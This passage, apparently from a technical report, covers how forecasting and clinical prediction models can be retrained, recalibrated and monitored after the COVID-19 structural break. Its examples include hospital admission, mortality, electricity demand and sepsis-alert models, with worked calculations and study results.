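When a second break reverses the first, early data can be more useful than recent data, as Pesaran and Timmermann point out. But each of their methods uses an unbroken stretch of data up to the present, so none can include 2019 without 2020. Napoli and colleagues' 12- and 24-month windows, which were about equally accurate after the pandemic, have the same limitation. Anatolyev and Kitov (2007), in *Using all observations when forecasting under structural breaks*, keep every observation and give each period between breaks its own weight, which lowered the error in their simulations.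 A forecaster could use such weights to make 2019 count for more than 2020.

The date of the break matters too. Pesaran and Timmermann simulated series of 100 observations with a break after the 75th and compared several methods with a model fitted to all the data.

| Reduction in mean squared error | Smaller break | Larger break |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New data only, known date | 25% | 63% |
| New data only, estimated date | 14% | 60% |
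| Average of forecasts from many windows, no date | 21% | 44% |

Averaging forecasts from windows of different lengths works well when the break is small and hard to date, but it loses a lot of accuracy when the break is large. The start of a lockdown resembles a large break with a known date, while the end of a crisis is often closer to a small break that is hard to date. However, the simulated breaks were sudden, and a crisis may end gradually.

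Admission models have far more observations than monthly forecasts do. The general hospital near Perth saw about 6,200 emergency patients a month, enough to estimate an admission rate of 30% with a standard error of 0.6 percentage points. If the rate has changed by more than that, adding old data to even one month of new data makes the estimate of the current rate worse. For the 2,251 first-wave surgical patients in Munich, the standard error on a death rate of 1% is about 0.2 points, or a fifth of the rate, so old data would help unless the rate had changed by more than that. Models with many inputs also gain more from old data, because they must estimate a weight for each input.

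### Treating the crisis as noise

Instead of deleting the pandemic months, a forecaster can keep them and allow them larger errors. Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, did this with a vector autoregression (VAR), a model that predicts several economic series from their own and each other's recent values. They fitted it to monthly American data from December 1988 to May 2020, so all but the last three months or so came from before the crisis. Their model has the form

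y(t) = prediction from past values + s(t) × ε(t),

where ε(t) is an error of ordinary size and s(t) scales it up. The scale is 1 in normal months. For March, April and May 2020, the researchers estimated it at about 17, 70 and 20.

To fit the model, they divided each month's data by its scale, s, so a month's influence on the fit falls with the square of s. April 2020 counts 1/4,900 as much as an ordinary month. When they treated the three months as ordinary data, the model's estimates of how the economy responds to a rise in unemployment became explosive. When they dropped them, the estimates were very similar to those from their own method.

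Dropping the months may therefore be good enough for a point forecast, which gives a single number. But a model fitted without them is based only on errors of ordinary size, so its forecast ranges are too narrow for a period when large errors are still likely. Lenza and Primiceri instead assume that the scale's excess over its normal value of 1 shrinks by about 20% a month. A scale of 20 in May 2020 would fall to 16 in June and to 2.3 by May 2021, when a one-month forecast range that is normally ±2% would be ±4.6%.

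Lenza and Primiceri had no data from after May 2020, so they assumed that rate of decline and could not check their ranges against later outcomes. In 2020 they wrote that dropping the months "vastly underestimates uncertainty", but in the abstract of the published version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (2022), they wrote only that it "may underestimate uncertainty".

Hospitals face the same problem when they decide how many spare staff to have on call. Napoli and colleagues' forecasts were less accurate after the pandemic than before it, so a manager who deleted the pandemic months from the data and expected errors no larger than those before the pandemic would have had too few spare staff.

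Lenza and Primiceri scale the errors of all series by the same factor, although a lockdown affects employment far more than prices. *Pandemic Priors* (Cascaldi-Garcia, 2022) avoids this assumption by giving each month from March to August 2020 its own indicator, with a separate effect on each series. These six months make up about 1% of the data, which run from January 1975 to March 2022. With the indicators, the model forecast that American unemployment would fall for about eight months after March 2022 before rising, whereas without them it forecast a rise almost immediately.

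A few months can matter this much because ordinary fitting minimises squared errors. An error 70 times the usual size counts as much as 4,900 usual ones, so fitting the model will reduce that error even if that makes its other predictions less accurate.

If the indicators can absorb everything unusual about the six months, the result is the same as deleting those months. In another version of *Pandemic Priors*, Cascaldi-Garcia found that the best setting discounted most, but not all, of the information from the pandemic.

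Deleting months also leaves gaps in the inputs. A model that uses visits from a year earlier needs a figure for April 2020 to forecast April 2021, even if April 2020 is not in its training data. The code accompanying *Large datasets for the Euro Area and its member countries* (2024) lets users treat industrial production and similar series as missing for 2020 and 2021, and estimate them from prices and financial data. A hospital could similarly fill the gaps with the number of visits it would have expected. But these substitutes will be smoother than real counts, so a model that treats them as real data will again understate its uncertainty.

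### Marking lockdowns

A lockdown indicator can help less than expected, even when the forecaster knows all the dates. In *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models*, Zimmermann and Ziel (2024) forecast demand up to a year ahead in 24 European countries. They started forecasts on 100 dates between 2019 and early 2023 and fitted each model to the preceding four years, so some models had only pre-pandemic training data while others also had data from the pandemic.

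Their main model estimates the current level of demand and extends it into the future. In spring 2020 it projected the lockdown's low demand far into the following year, although demand recovered soon after restrictions eased. For France and Germany, the researchers then added an indicator for every week with a lockdown, including weeks in the forecast period. They estimated that lockdowns reduced demand by 5.6 gigawatts in France and 3.3 in Germany.

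| Average error in gigawatts | France | Germany |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main model | 3.76 | 2.32 |
| With lockdown indicator | 3.60 | 2.29 |
| Without the changing level | 3.53 | 2.40 |

The indicator reduced the average error by 4% in France and 1% in Germany. The gains were larger for forecasts made in spring 2020, but nobody then knew when later lockdowns would begin or end, so a live forecast would probably have gained less. In France, removing the changing level worked better than adding the indicator, but Zimmermann and Ziel advise against removing it because demand also has lasting shifts that a model should follow. They conclude that breaks such as lockdowns remain hard to capture even with hindsight. One reason is that a single indicator gives every lockdown the same effect, while people's behaviour changed from one to the next.

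The documentation for Prophet, free forecasting software from Facebook, recommends treating lockdowns as one-off holidays. The holiday feature is normally for recurring events such as Christmas. If the user enters only past dates for a lockdown, Prophet estimates its effect on those days and leaves it out of its forecasts.

An example in Prophet's documentation uses daily pedestrian counts from a sensor in central Melbourne. With default settings, Prophet treats the lockdowns and the rebounds after them as part of the long-term trend, so its forecast for 2022 is overly optimistic. Marking four lockdowns between March 2020 and June 2021 as holidays produces a more moderate forecast, which the documentation calls reasonable but does not compare with later counts.

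Modelling a lockdown as a one-off holiday captures lasting changes poorly. If office workers keep working from home two days a week, the count stays low after the lockdown ends, and the trend has to account for the difference. By default, Prophet allows changes in the trend only in the first 80% of the data, though users can extend this range. With five years of data, the default rules out any new change in the last year, which could be the entire period since the new pattern began.

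Forecasters can also fit separate weekly patterns before and after COVID-19. In Melbourne, the busiest day moved from Friday to Saturday. But the "post-COVID" period in the example starts on 21 March 2020, at the beginning of the first lockdown, so the new pattern comes entirely from pandemic data. The documentation warns that confident forecasts are difficult while rules keep changing, and recommends retraining often and stating uncertainty clearly.

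COVID-19 case and death counts are another way to mark the crisis. Ghanavati and Mosallaei (2026), in *Short-Term Electricity Demand Forecasting for New England*, trained models on data from February 2020 to March 2022 and tested them on data from August 2022 to February 2023. This is a rare test of crisis-trained models after the acute phase, and the best model had a MAPE of only 1.87%. Its most influential input was the previous day's demand, which helps a model follow a new level of demand even if it was trained on crisis data.

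Removing the COVID-19 inputs reduced the typical error of three models by 0.8 to 1.7% and increased it by 3.2% in a fourth. The researchers conclude that forecasters should exclude or discount such inputs once behaviour has stabilised. The differences in error are too small to support that conclusion, because refitting one of the models with the same settings and inputs changed its error by 5%. The researchers also did not train a model on earlier years, so the study does not show whether adding normal data would have helped.

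### Full return, partial return or new regime

Official statisticians distinguish three kinds of unusual value. An additive outlier affects one period, a transitory change fades, and a level shift lasts. Eurostat's *Guidance on time-series treatment in the context of the COVID-19 crisis* lists these as the main options for marking the crisis. In this example, visits drop by 40, and 70% of a transitory effect carries over from each month to the next.

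| Effect on visits | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Additive outlier | −40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Transitory change | −40 | −28 | −20 | −14 |
| Level shift | −40 | −40 | −40 | −40 |

The three types of outlier look identical in the first month, so choosing one is a guess that later data may overturn. New Zealand's official statisticians marked the June 2020 quarter as an additive outlier in the affected series to protect their seasonal estimates, according to Scoop's *Update On COVID-19 And Seasonal Adjustment*.

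If demand has fully returned to its old pattern, the forecaster should keep the data from before the crisis and delete or mark the crisis months. Giving the crisis months a very low weight works about as well and is safer if some traces of the crisis remain. Those months should still inform the forecast ranges if another disruption is possible.

When demand only partly returns to its pre-crisis level, a model needs to take the new level from recent months and the seasonal pattern from older ones, if that pattern has survived. Suppose January used to be 20% busier than average and the average has fallen from 100 to 90 visits. The January forecast is then 90 × 1.2 = 108. Adding a marker for the level shift lets one model use both sets of months. Deleting the crisis months without adding the marker would leave the forecast too high.

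Shoppers have a similar mixture of old and new habits. Adulyasak, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Retail Analytics in the New Normal*, expected online grocery shopping to last but extreme prices for hand sanitiser to be temporary. Some habits barely changed. For example, people who buy pasta still tend to buy sauce. The researchers therefore advise against training only on recent data, which may also be too scarce. They recommend dividing past sales into normal, panic-buying and post-pandemic periods, drawing a random sample from each earlier period, and adjusting the proportions until the model performs well enough. A retailer who tries many mixtures should test the chosen one on later sales, because a mixture may fit the recent months by luck.

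In a new regime, where the old relations no longer hold, the forecaster should train only on data from after the break once there are enough. That can take a long time for a seasonal series. *Forecasting emergency department visits in the reference hospital of the Balearic Islands* considered the full year of 2022 too little data for retraining. Until a second winter has passed, a forecaster can fit a simple model with few inputs to the new data, or average its forecasts with those of a model that also uses older data.

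## Recalibrating and retraining

Choosing better training months helps only if the model is refitted, and a smaller update is often enough. The smallest update changes only one number in the model. Larger updates can correct more kinds of error, but they need more recent outcomes, which are scarce after a break. According to *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, simple updating is often sufficient when the new data differ little from the old.

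### Shifting the intercept

The smallest repair adds a constant *a* to every patient's log odds:

new log odds = *a* + old log odds

In the American data, the hospitalisation rate fell from 7.7% in late 2020 to 1.8% in spring 2022. The log odds of 7.7% are ln(0.077/0.923) = −2.48, and those of 1.8% are −4.00, so *a* is −1.52. Adding −1.52 to the log odds multiplies the odds by 0.22.

| Old risk | Old odds | New odds | New risk |
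| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.250 | 0.055 | 5.2% |
| 50% | 1.000 | 0.220 | 18.0% |

These new risks are exactly right only for a pure base-rate shift. In that case, patients would look healthier overall in 2022, because fewer of them would have the features typical of hospital cases. If the mix of patients had stayed the same, a shift of −1.52 would be too small. Suppose 90% of patients had an old risk of 4% and 10% had an old risk of 41%, which averages 7.7%. After the shift, the model would predict 21 admissions per 1,000 patients, compared with the actual 18.

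Estimating *a* from recent patients is therefore safer than calculating it from the two rates. Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017), in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, use a logistic regression that keeps the old log odds fixed and estimates only *a*. The average predicted risk then equals the observed rate.

One example is a model that predicts death after brain injury. In the data used to build it, 24% of patients died, compared with 34% in a newer group. The two rates imply a shift of +0.49 in log odds, but the fitted shift was −0.01 because the model's inputs already accounted for the difference. A prostate cancer model needed a shift of 2.58, nearly twice what its outcome rates implied.

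The Barcelona mortality model needed a different correction in each wave, even though the death rate stayed near 20%. Sabzevari and colleagues compared predicted with actual deaths and found that the constant to add to the predicted log-odds fell from +0.17 in the first wave to −0.12 in the second and −0.32 in the third. The third-wave correction would lower a predicted risk of 25% to 19.5%. The researchers found no clear sign that the inputs as a whole had become more or less predictive, but with only 38 deaths in the second wave and 71 in the third, they could have missed a moderate change.

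Another early-pandemic model gave a similar result on 2,892 later COVID-19 patients at the same six hospitals. It ranked patients by risk only modestly worse than before, but a smaller share of its warnings came true because deaths and ventilation had become rarer. *Assessment of the Performance Consistency of an Adverse Outcome Prediction Tool* concludes that such models may keep their discrimination after recalibration. However, the model ranked younger patients less well, and shifting the intercept cannot fix this because it leaves the patients in the same order.

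### When risk factors change weight

An intercept shift goes wrong when risk falls for only some patients. *SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variants BA.1 and BA.2 both show similarly reduced disease severity* compares infections in Germany between November 2021 and April 2022. The hospitalisation rate among people aged 35 and over was much lower with Omicron than with Delta, the previous variant, but among children under 15 it was the same for both variants.

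Suppose a model had learned each age group's rate under Delta. The overall rate fell from 8.3% to 3.0%, which implies a shift of about −1.1 in log-odds. The last two columns show the model's predictions after each of two corrections.

| Age | Delta | Omicron BA.1 | Intercept shifted | Intercept and slope changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 15 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| The rest, mostly 15 to 34 | 2.6% | 1.2% | 0.9% | 2.0% |
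| 35 and over | 13.6% | 5.0% | 5.1% | 5.0% |

With the intercept shifted, the model predicts 14 admissions among 2,738 infected children, but there were 40. A hospital that checked only the total would barely notice, because it would be just 8% too low.

The next repair also multiplies the old log odds by a slope, *b*:

new log odds = *a* + *b* × old log odds

A slope below 1 brings high and low risks closer together. With *b* = 0.53 and *a* = −1.97, the model is right for the youngest and oldest groups but predicts 2.0% for the group in between, whose rate was 1.2%. The slope changes the weight of every input by the same factor, so it cannot adjust the effect of age separately. In a model with more inputs, a healthy 40-year-old and a child who both had an original risk of 1.5% would both keep it.

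Adjusting the slope works better when the original model's predictions were generally too extreme. According to *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, this often happens with models built on small samples, and shifting the intercept alone is typically not enough to correct them. Like an intercept shift, a slope adjustment leaves the AUROC unchanged as long as *b* is positive.

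### How many recent outcomes a repair needs

Vergouwe and colleagues set no minimum number of outcomes, but the error from having too few can be roughly estimated. For a rare outcome, the standard error of *a* is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of times it occurred in the recent data. With 18 admissions among a thousand patients, the standard error is 0.24, so the corrected odds could easily be 40% too low or 60% too high.

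| Repair | Numbers to estimate | Recent cases needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intercept | 1 | About 100, to get the odds right to within 20% |
| Intercept and slope | 2 | About 100, to get *b* right to within 0.2 if patients' risks vary widely |
| All weights | One per input, plus the intercept | Often 20 or more per weight |

At an admission rate of 1.8%, it takes about 5,600 patients to get 100 admissions. A busy emergency department that admits 30% of its patients needs only days to record enough admissions for an intercept shift.

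The last row is the least certain. Vergouwe and colleagues had about 19 cases per weight both for the prostate cancer model and for a model of serious infections in feverish children. Refitting all the weights slightly improved how well the infection model ranked patients, but it made the prostate cancer model worse because the new weights partly fitted chance patterns in the 278 new patients.

Their testing procedure selects among the repairs. It first tests whether a full refit predicts the recent outcomes clearly better than the original model, and keeps the original if it doesn't. Otherwise it compares the refit with an intercept shift, then with a change of intercept and slope, and selects the first of these that the refit does not clearly outperform. For the prostate cancer model, it selected the intercept shift.

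In simulations with 20 cases per weight, the procedure's weights had between a twelfth and a fifth of the squared error of a full refit. But the simulated patients followed the original model exactly, which favours any method that tends to leave a model unchanged. The gain would be smaller after a real break in the data.

Developers can also train a model on old data and then recalibrate it on new data. *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* describes a method that fits the weights to all the available data and then sets the intercept using only the patients of interest. This might have helped the general hospital near Perth, where recent admission rates had little influence on each retraining.

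### New inputs and new models

If vaccination has changed the risk, the model can take it as an input:

new log odds = *a* + *b* × old log odds + *c* × vaccinated

Here "vaccinated" is 1 for vaccinated patients and 0 for others. A Dutch model for COVID-19 patients in primary care did not use vaccination status as an input. It predicted a 19% risk of hospital admission for recently vaccinated patients, but 13% were admitted, according to *Development and validation of a risk prediction model for hospital admission*. Setting *c* to −0.45 would remove that gap and leave the predictions for unvaccinated patients unchanged. Few patients were vaccinated, so the right value of *c* is uncertain.

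Estimating *c* requires recent outcomes from both vaccinated and unvaccinated patients, and there may be none immediately after a change. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* contrasts models that learn from data with systems that follow written rules. After a drug safety alert, staff can edit a rule the same day, but a model has no examples of the new practice to learn from.

Some developers replace the model, as QCOVID's developers did with each new version. Bui and colleagues built their model from the records of 198,174 American veterans. It has 84 inputs, including vaccinations and antiviral treatments, and they also made a shorter version with 19. Few hospitals have that much data. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, a review of models in clinical use, found signs that these models often lack an updating strategy.

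### Intercept correction for totals

A forecast of total visits has no log odds, but it can be persistently too high or too low in the same way. Intercept correction adds recent error back to the forecast:

corrected forecast = forecast + average of recent (actual − forecast)

Suppose a model forecast 100 visits in each of the last four months and the actual numbers were 88, 93, 86 and 93. The forecasts were too high by an average of 10 visits, so a forecast of 100 for next month is lowered to 90.

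The correction also adds some of the chance variation in those months. If monthly visits vary randomly with a standard deviation of 10, the expected squared errors are as follows.

| Persistent error in the model | No correction | Last month's error | Average of 4 months | Average of 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 visits | 100 | 200 | 125 | 108 |
| 5 visits | 125 | 200 | 125 | 108 |
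| 10 visits | 200 | 200 | 125 | 108 |

Correcting a forecast by last month's error alone makes an accurate model much worse, and the model has to be off by 10 visits before the correction does as well as no correction. Correcting by the average error over a longer period is better while conditions stay the same.

When a crisis ends, correcting forecasts by a long average of past errors can keep them inaccurate for months. Suppose a model trained before the crisis forecasts 100 visits a month, a lockdown cuts visits to 60, and a correction based on the model's average error over the previous four months lowers the forecast to 60. When visits return to 100, the corrected forecasts for the next four months are 60, 70, 80 and 90, while the uncorrected model would have been right from the first month. A forecaster who knows when the lockdown ended should therefore discard the errors from before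 that date.

Shifting the intercept of the patient model is usually a better way to fix a bed forecast than correcting the total. If the model predicts 60 admissions and doctors admit 50, subtracting 10 beds fixes that day's total. On a quiet day with a forecast of 30, the same correction gives 20. The true number is probably nearer 25, because the error grows with the number of patients. Correcting the total also leaves every patient's probability too high.

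### Weekly or monthly retraining

The most detailed evidence on how often to retrain an admission model comes from Perth Children's Hospital. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, published in *Emergency Medicine Australasia* in 2026, uses 409,307 emergency visits from July 2018 to June 2024. The researchers simulated five years of live use, comparing nine retraining schedules, from weekly to once every three years, with a model that was never retrained. The initial training data came from before the pandemic, and the data for later versions also included pandemic visits.

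The model combines the predictions of four smaller models. It uses what staff record at triage, including free-text notes, which a language model trained on clinical writing converts into numbers.

| Retraining | Average bed error over five years | Bed error in 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weekly | 2.57 | 1.79 |
| Fortnightly | 2.61 | – |
| Monthly | 2.73 | – |
| Never | – | 10.6 |

Weekly, fortnightly and monthly retraining performed about equally well, and monthly retraining needed a quarter of the computing of weekly retraining. With longer intervals, the bed error rose steadily, while the AUROC stayed stable (it averaged 0.843 with weekly retraining).

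The name of the study's measure, "absolute mean daily bed error", suggests that errors in opposite directions cancel, as they probably did in the general hospital's figures. If so, an error of 1.79 would mean that the weekly model had little persistent bias but that its typical error on a single day was larger.

At the general hospital, the retrained models' errors in forecasting beds kept rising over the years. Here, by contrast, the weekly model's error in 2024 was below its five-year average. The difference may be due to more frequent retraining or to a training window that drops old visits.

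The study compared the static model only with fully retrained models, so it did not test a monthly intercept shift. Such a shift would probably have removed much of the static model's error of 10.6 beds, since most of that error was bias.

### A COVID-19 model that updates itself

Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, compared small adjustments to a model with full refits. They trained a version of NOCOS, the New York mortality model, on 7,346 COVID-19 patients admitted to 11 hospitals between 2 March and 22 April 2020. They then replayed the records of 25,677 patients admitted up to early April 2022, in order of arrival. The test covered the Alpha, Delta and Omicron waves but no period after them.

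After every 500 new patients, the system checks the model's predictions for the latest 2,000. It measures the average gap between the predicted risks and a smooth curve of the observed risks. If the gap exceeds 3 percentage points, it updates the model using those 2,000 patients. At a death rate of 11%, the standard error of the rate among 2,000 patients is 0.7 percentage points, so random variation should seldom trigger an update.

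The outcome is survival for 28 days, so the system waits 28 days before it applies an update to new patients. The results were too optimistic when it used outcomes immediately. The 2,000-patient window adds a further delay, because the hospitals admitted about 36 of these patients a day on average. The window therefore took nearly two months to fill, and longer between waves.

The researchers also built a logistic regression and an XGBoost model for comparison. The table gives the calibration gap over the whole test, with the AUROC in brackets.

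| Update | NOCOS | Logistic regression | XGBoost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.119 (0.758) | 0.116 (0.759) | 0.109 (0.762) |
| Intercept | 0.021 (0.753) | 0.017 (0.754) | 0.015 (0.759) |
| Intercept and slope | 0.016 (0.755) | 0.015 (0.756) | 0.016 (0.759) |
| All weights | 0.014 (0.749) | 0.018 (0.756) | 0.015 (0.749) |
| All weights, with inputs chosen again | 0.019 (0.758) | 0.016 (0.746) | 0.017 (0.736) |

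Without updates, NOCOS's predictions were off by 11.9 percentage points on average, when only 10.9% of patients died. In a decision analysis, over a wide range of thresholds, using it would have been worse than the best simple policy (treating everyone or no one as high-risk). Updating generally made it useful again.

Shifting the intercept alone removed more than 80% of the calibration gap in all three models. Refitting the weights brought almost no further improvement and often made the ranking slightly worse. Levy and colleagues chose to update the intercept and slope for NOCOS and the logistic regression, and only the intercept for XGBoost.

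The researchers chose the window size and the 0.03 trigger using data up to mid-November 2021, which covers most of the test period, so both settings may suit these patients unusually well. The figures also pool two years of predictions, so if an updated model's predictions were too high in one wave and too low in the next, the errors could partly cancel. Neither problem is large enough to explain a drop from 0.119 to 0.016.

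A trigger of 3 percentage points would work poorly for a rarer outcome. A model that predicts an admission rate of 1.8% when the true rate is 3.2% would not trigger an update, even though it underestimates admissions by almost half.

### Chasing noise and temporary conditions

Updating a model on only a short window of recent data can make it fit random variation. Suppose a hospital with 200 emergency visits a day and an admission rate of 30% resets its model's intercept every week using only that week's patients. Chance alone would typically move the predicted daily total by about two beds. Using the past month's patients would halve that. A hospital can retrain every week and avoid this problem by using many months of data each time.

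A statistical test before each update gives some protection. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* applied Vergouwe's procedure to a model of survival after lung transplants from 2010 to 2015. Of 24 quarterly checks, 12 led to no change and only five led to a full refit. If nothing had changed, only one or two updates would be expected by chance, so most of the 12 updates were probably responses to real changes.

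Such a test can't show whether a real change will last. In the first example, the repair lowered the patient's estimated risk from 20% to 5.2%. But by early 2023 the American hospitalisation rate had risen to 3.2%, and the same calculation would put this patient's risk at 9.0%.

A crisis also brings both temporary and lasting changes. Andonov and colleagues found that the mix of operations in Munich had almost returned to normal after the second wave. But anaesthetists had begun to record patients' ASA scores, a rating of general health, more carefully, and continued to do so. A model refitted during the first wave would have learned from both changes, but only the change in recording was still useful a year later.

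Hospitals can limit this risk by updating only the part of the model that changes quickly, as in the London forecaster, which used waiting times from only the past six weeks. They can also keep the old version running in the background, without showing staff its forecasts. If conditions return to normal, the old version's errors will shrink and staff can switch back without waiting for new training data.

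### Outcomes that the model has influenced

A model can also bias the data used to update it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, so some of the predicted cases never happen, and the model appears to overestimate risk. Recalibrating it would lower its predictions, and doctors might stop giving the treatment that had prevented those cases.

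In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) analyse what happens when hospitals repeatedly update a model. In one of their examples, a model identifies a drug that raises the risk of emergency admission, and doctors take patients off it. Analysts then fit a new model to the original prescriptions and the later outcomes. The patients listed as taking the drug did well because they had stopped, so the new model underestimates the drug's danger.

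Suppose a patient's risk without intervention is 50%. In the gradual case below, doctors do more when the predicted risk is higher, so the actual risk becomes 50% × (1 − predicted risk). In the threshold case, they intervene only if the predicted risk is at least 30%, which cuts the actual risk to 10%. Each version of the model predicts exactly the risk that resulted when doctors used the previous version.

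| Version | Gradual response | Response at a threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 10% |
| 3 | 38% | 50% |
| 4 | 31% | 10% |

With the gradual response, the predictions settle at 33%, which is the patient's risk given the care that a prediction of 33% prompts. A doctor who reads it as the risk without care will provide too little care. With the threshold, the patient gets treatment only under every second version of the model. Liley and colleagues prove that smooth responses can produce both patterns, settling and alternating. The predictions alternate permanently between two values if, near the point where they would otherwise settle, a small rise in the prediction lowers the actual risk by more than the rise itself.

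Feedback can also make a wrong prediction come true. If a model gives a patient a poor prognosis and doctors offer less treatment as a result, the patient is more likely to die. Retraining the model on that death then reinforces the original error.

Both effects may have applied to NOCOS. Levy and colleagues report that triage teams used it extensively and palliative care teams used it when discussing treatment with patients. Earlier predictions may therefore have influenced some of the deaths and recoveries in the data. The fall in mortality had other obvious causes, such as better treatment and vaccination, but the study had no comparison group of patients whose doctors did not see the predictions.

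Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues propose creating a "holdout set" of people whose care is not guided by the risk score, and updating the model using only their outcomes. A larger holdout set makes the update more accurate, but more people then go without interventions that might help them. For a bed forecast the harm is small, because a hospital can withhold the forecast from planners on a few random days. For a model that warns of septic shock, withholding the score could lead to deaths, and doctors may reasonably refuse. Analysts could instead record which treatments each warning prompted and include them in the model, but this works only if the records include everything doctors did in response.

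## Monitoring AI systems through structural breaks

In the spring of 2020, nurses at the University of Michigan's hospital reported getting too many alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The alerts came from a widely used model that Epic Systems, which sells health-record software, had built before the pandemic. The hospital turned the alerts off in April, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

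Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) describe the decision in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, and one of them chaired the committee that made it. They attribute the false alarms to changes in patients' demographics, which would be covariate shift. They also write that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be concept drift. The second explanation is easier to understand because many feverish patients that April had a virus.

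In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the same model's alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. They counted at most one alert per patient per day and lined up the hospitals by the date of their first COVID-19 case.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Patients with an alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
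| First case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Part of the rise in the last column came from hospitals cancelling planned surgery, which left them with fewer and sicker patients. But even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the share would have risen only to 953/6,634, or 14%. The rest of the increase came from about 410 additional alerts a day, or 17 per hospital.

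Wong and colleagues counted the alerts but did not check whether they were correct, so the extra ones were not necessarily false. More than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died, and an alert for such a patient may have correctly indicated danger. It could still have been unhelpful, because hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections.

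### What British banks reported

The Bank of England surveyed 26 banks in August 2020 about their use of machine learning. About 35% of them, or roughly nine banks, reported that the pandemic had harmed their models' performance (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020, *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*). The survey presumably concerns mainly models built before the crisis and used during it.

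The researchers think the likely cause was large economic changes, such as rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance, where lenders let borrowers postpone payments. Banks had to recalibrate both traditional and machine-learning models.

The 26 banks surveyed held about 88% of all UK bank assets, according to the Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021). But the survey recorded only whether an effect was small or large, and did not measure errors or losses. It also relied on banks noticing problems. A loan can take many months to go bad, and forbearance can delay the first missed payment, so some banks may not have known by August how well their credit models were working.

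The Bank of England concluded that banks needed more continuous monitoring instead of relying on one-off validation. (It uses "concept drift" for a change in the statistical properties of the data, which is broader than a change in P(*y*|*x*).)

### A monitoring plan

A monitoring plan should begin with a written record of the regime that the training data come from. As well as dates, the record should list the rules in force, the services that were open, how the organisation counted cases, and any inputs that existed only because of the crisis. Without such a record, even a model's developers can lose track of where its training data came from. For example, the published accounts of the training data for QCOVID2 and the Amsterdam blood-culture model are inconsistent.

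Lending shows why the record of a dataset should include the rules in force when the data were collected. In 2020 the British government guaranteed Bounce Back Loans in full, and lenders did not assess whether borrowers could repay, as Bholat and colleagues describe. A credit model trained on these loans would learn from borrowers whom no bank had screened, and an analyst who saw only the repayment data five years later might not realise this.

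Most items in the record can change or end, so each should have an event that triggers a review. New Zealand replaced its alert levels, Google stopped updating its mobility data, and England cut back free testing. Staff could have reviewed their models on the dates of these events instead of waiting for a statistical test, which can take months or years to detect a gradual change. Someone has to be responsible for watching for each event, because the people who maintain a model may not hear that a clinic is changing its admission policy.

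The checklist by Finlayson and colleagues is a good source of events to include in a monitoring plan. It covers changes in technology, in patients and settings, and in behaviour, such as new measuring devices, new diagnosis codes, and payment rules that encourage doctors to record a condition more often. It also has a question about whether new diseases or other unexpected events have affected the model. It has no question about whether a crisis has ended, although those on disease incidence and patient behaviour would reveal some of the consequences. A plan should include the end of a crisis explicitly. Since the end often has no clear date, the plan should also require a review every few months for as long as crisis data make up much of the training set.

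The measures in the plan should include calibration and operational error as well as ranking, because a model can rank patients well and still predict the wrong number of beds, as the static model near Perth did. For an alert system, the operational measures are the number of alerts and the share of patients who trigger one. In the week after the first COVID-19 case, the number of sepsis alerts in the American hospitals was slightly lower than before, but the share of patients with an alert had already begun to rise. Neither measure requires knowing who had sepsis. The limit on alerts should be based on what staff can handle. If a ward's nurses can properly assess 20 alerts a shift, 30 is too many even if all are correct.

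A simple benchmark should run alongside the model, because a model can become less useful without its own error rising much. During the pandemic, the London bed-forecasting model lost more than half of its advantage over a rolling average, even though its own error did not rise much.

Staff should not switch methods after one bad week. Suppose the model's daily error is one bed smaller than the benchmark's on average, but the difference varies from day to day with a standard deviation of four beds. After a week, the standard error of the average difference is 4/√7 ≈ 1.5 beds, which is larger than the difference itself, so staff can't yet tell which method is better. It takes 64 days to reduce the standard error to half a bed, and longer if errors on neighbouring days are related.

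The plan also needs a fallback for when the model is switched off. Before hospitals had AI alerts for sepsis, they used simple rules such as the systemic inflammatory response syndrome criteria, which count signs like fever and fast breathing. COVID-19 causes both, so these rules might also have produced too many alerts in April 2020. A fallback should therefore not depend on the input that made the model unreliable. For some decisions, the best fallback is a simple policy that uses no model. Such a policy would often have worked better than the New York mortality model without updates.

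A hospital can keep a suspended model running in the background to see when it works again. Finlayson and colleagues recommend a similar silent run, with scores hidden from staff, before a hospital uses a model in a new setting.

Finally, one person or committee must have the authority to suspend the model. Michigan had such a committee, and nurses' reports reached it. Finlayson and colleagues recommend making it easy for clinicians to report problems and telling them what happened as a result. The same person or committee also decides when to restore the model, and should write down the conditions in advance. Otherwise the model may stay suspended after the crisis ends, or staff may restore it under pressure before anyone has tested it.

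### The rules in December 2026

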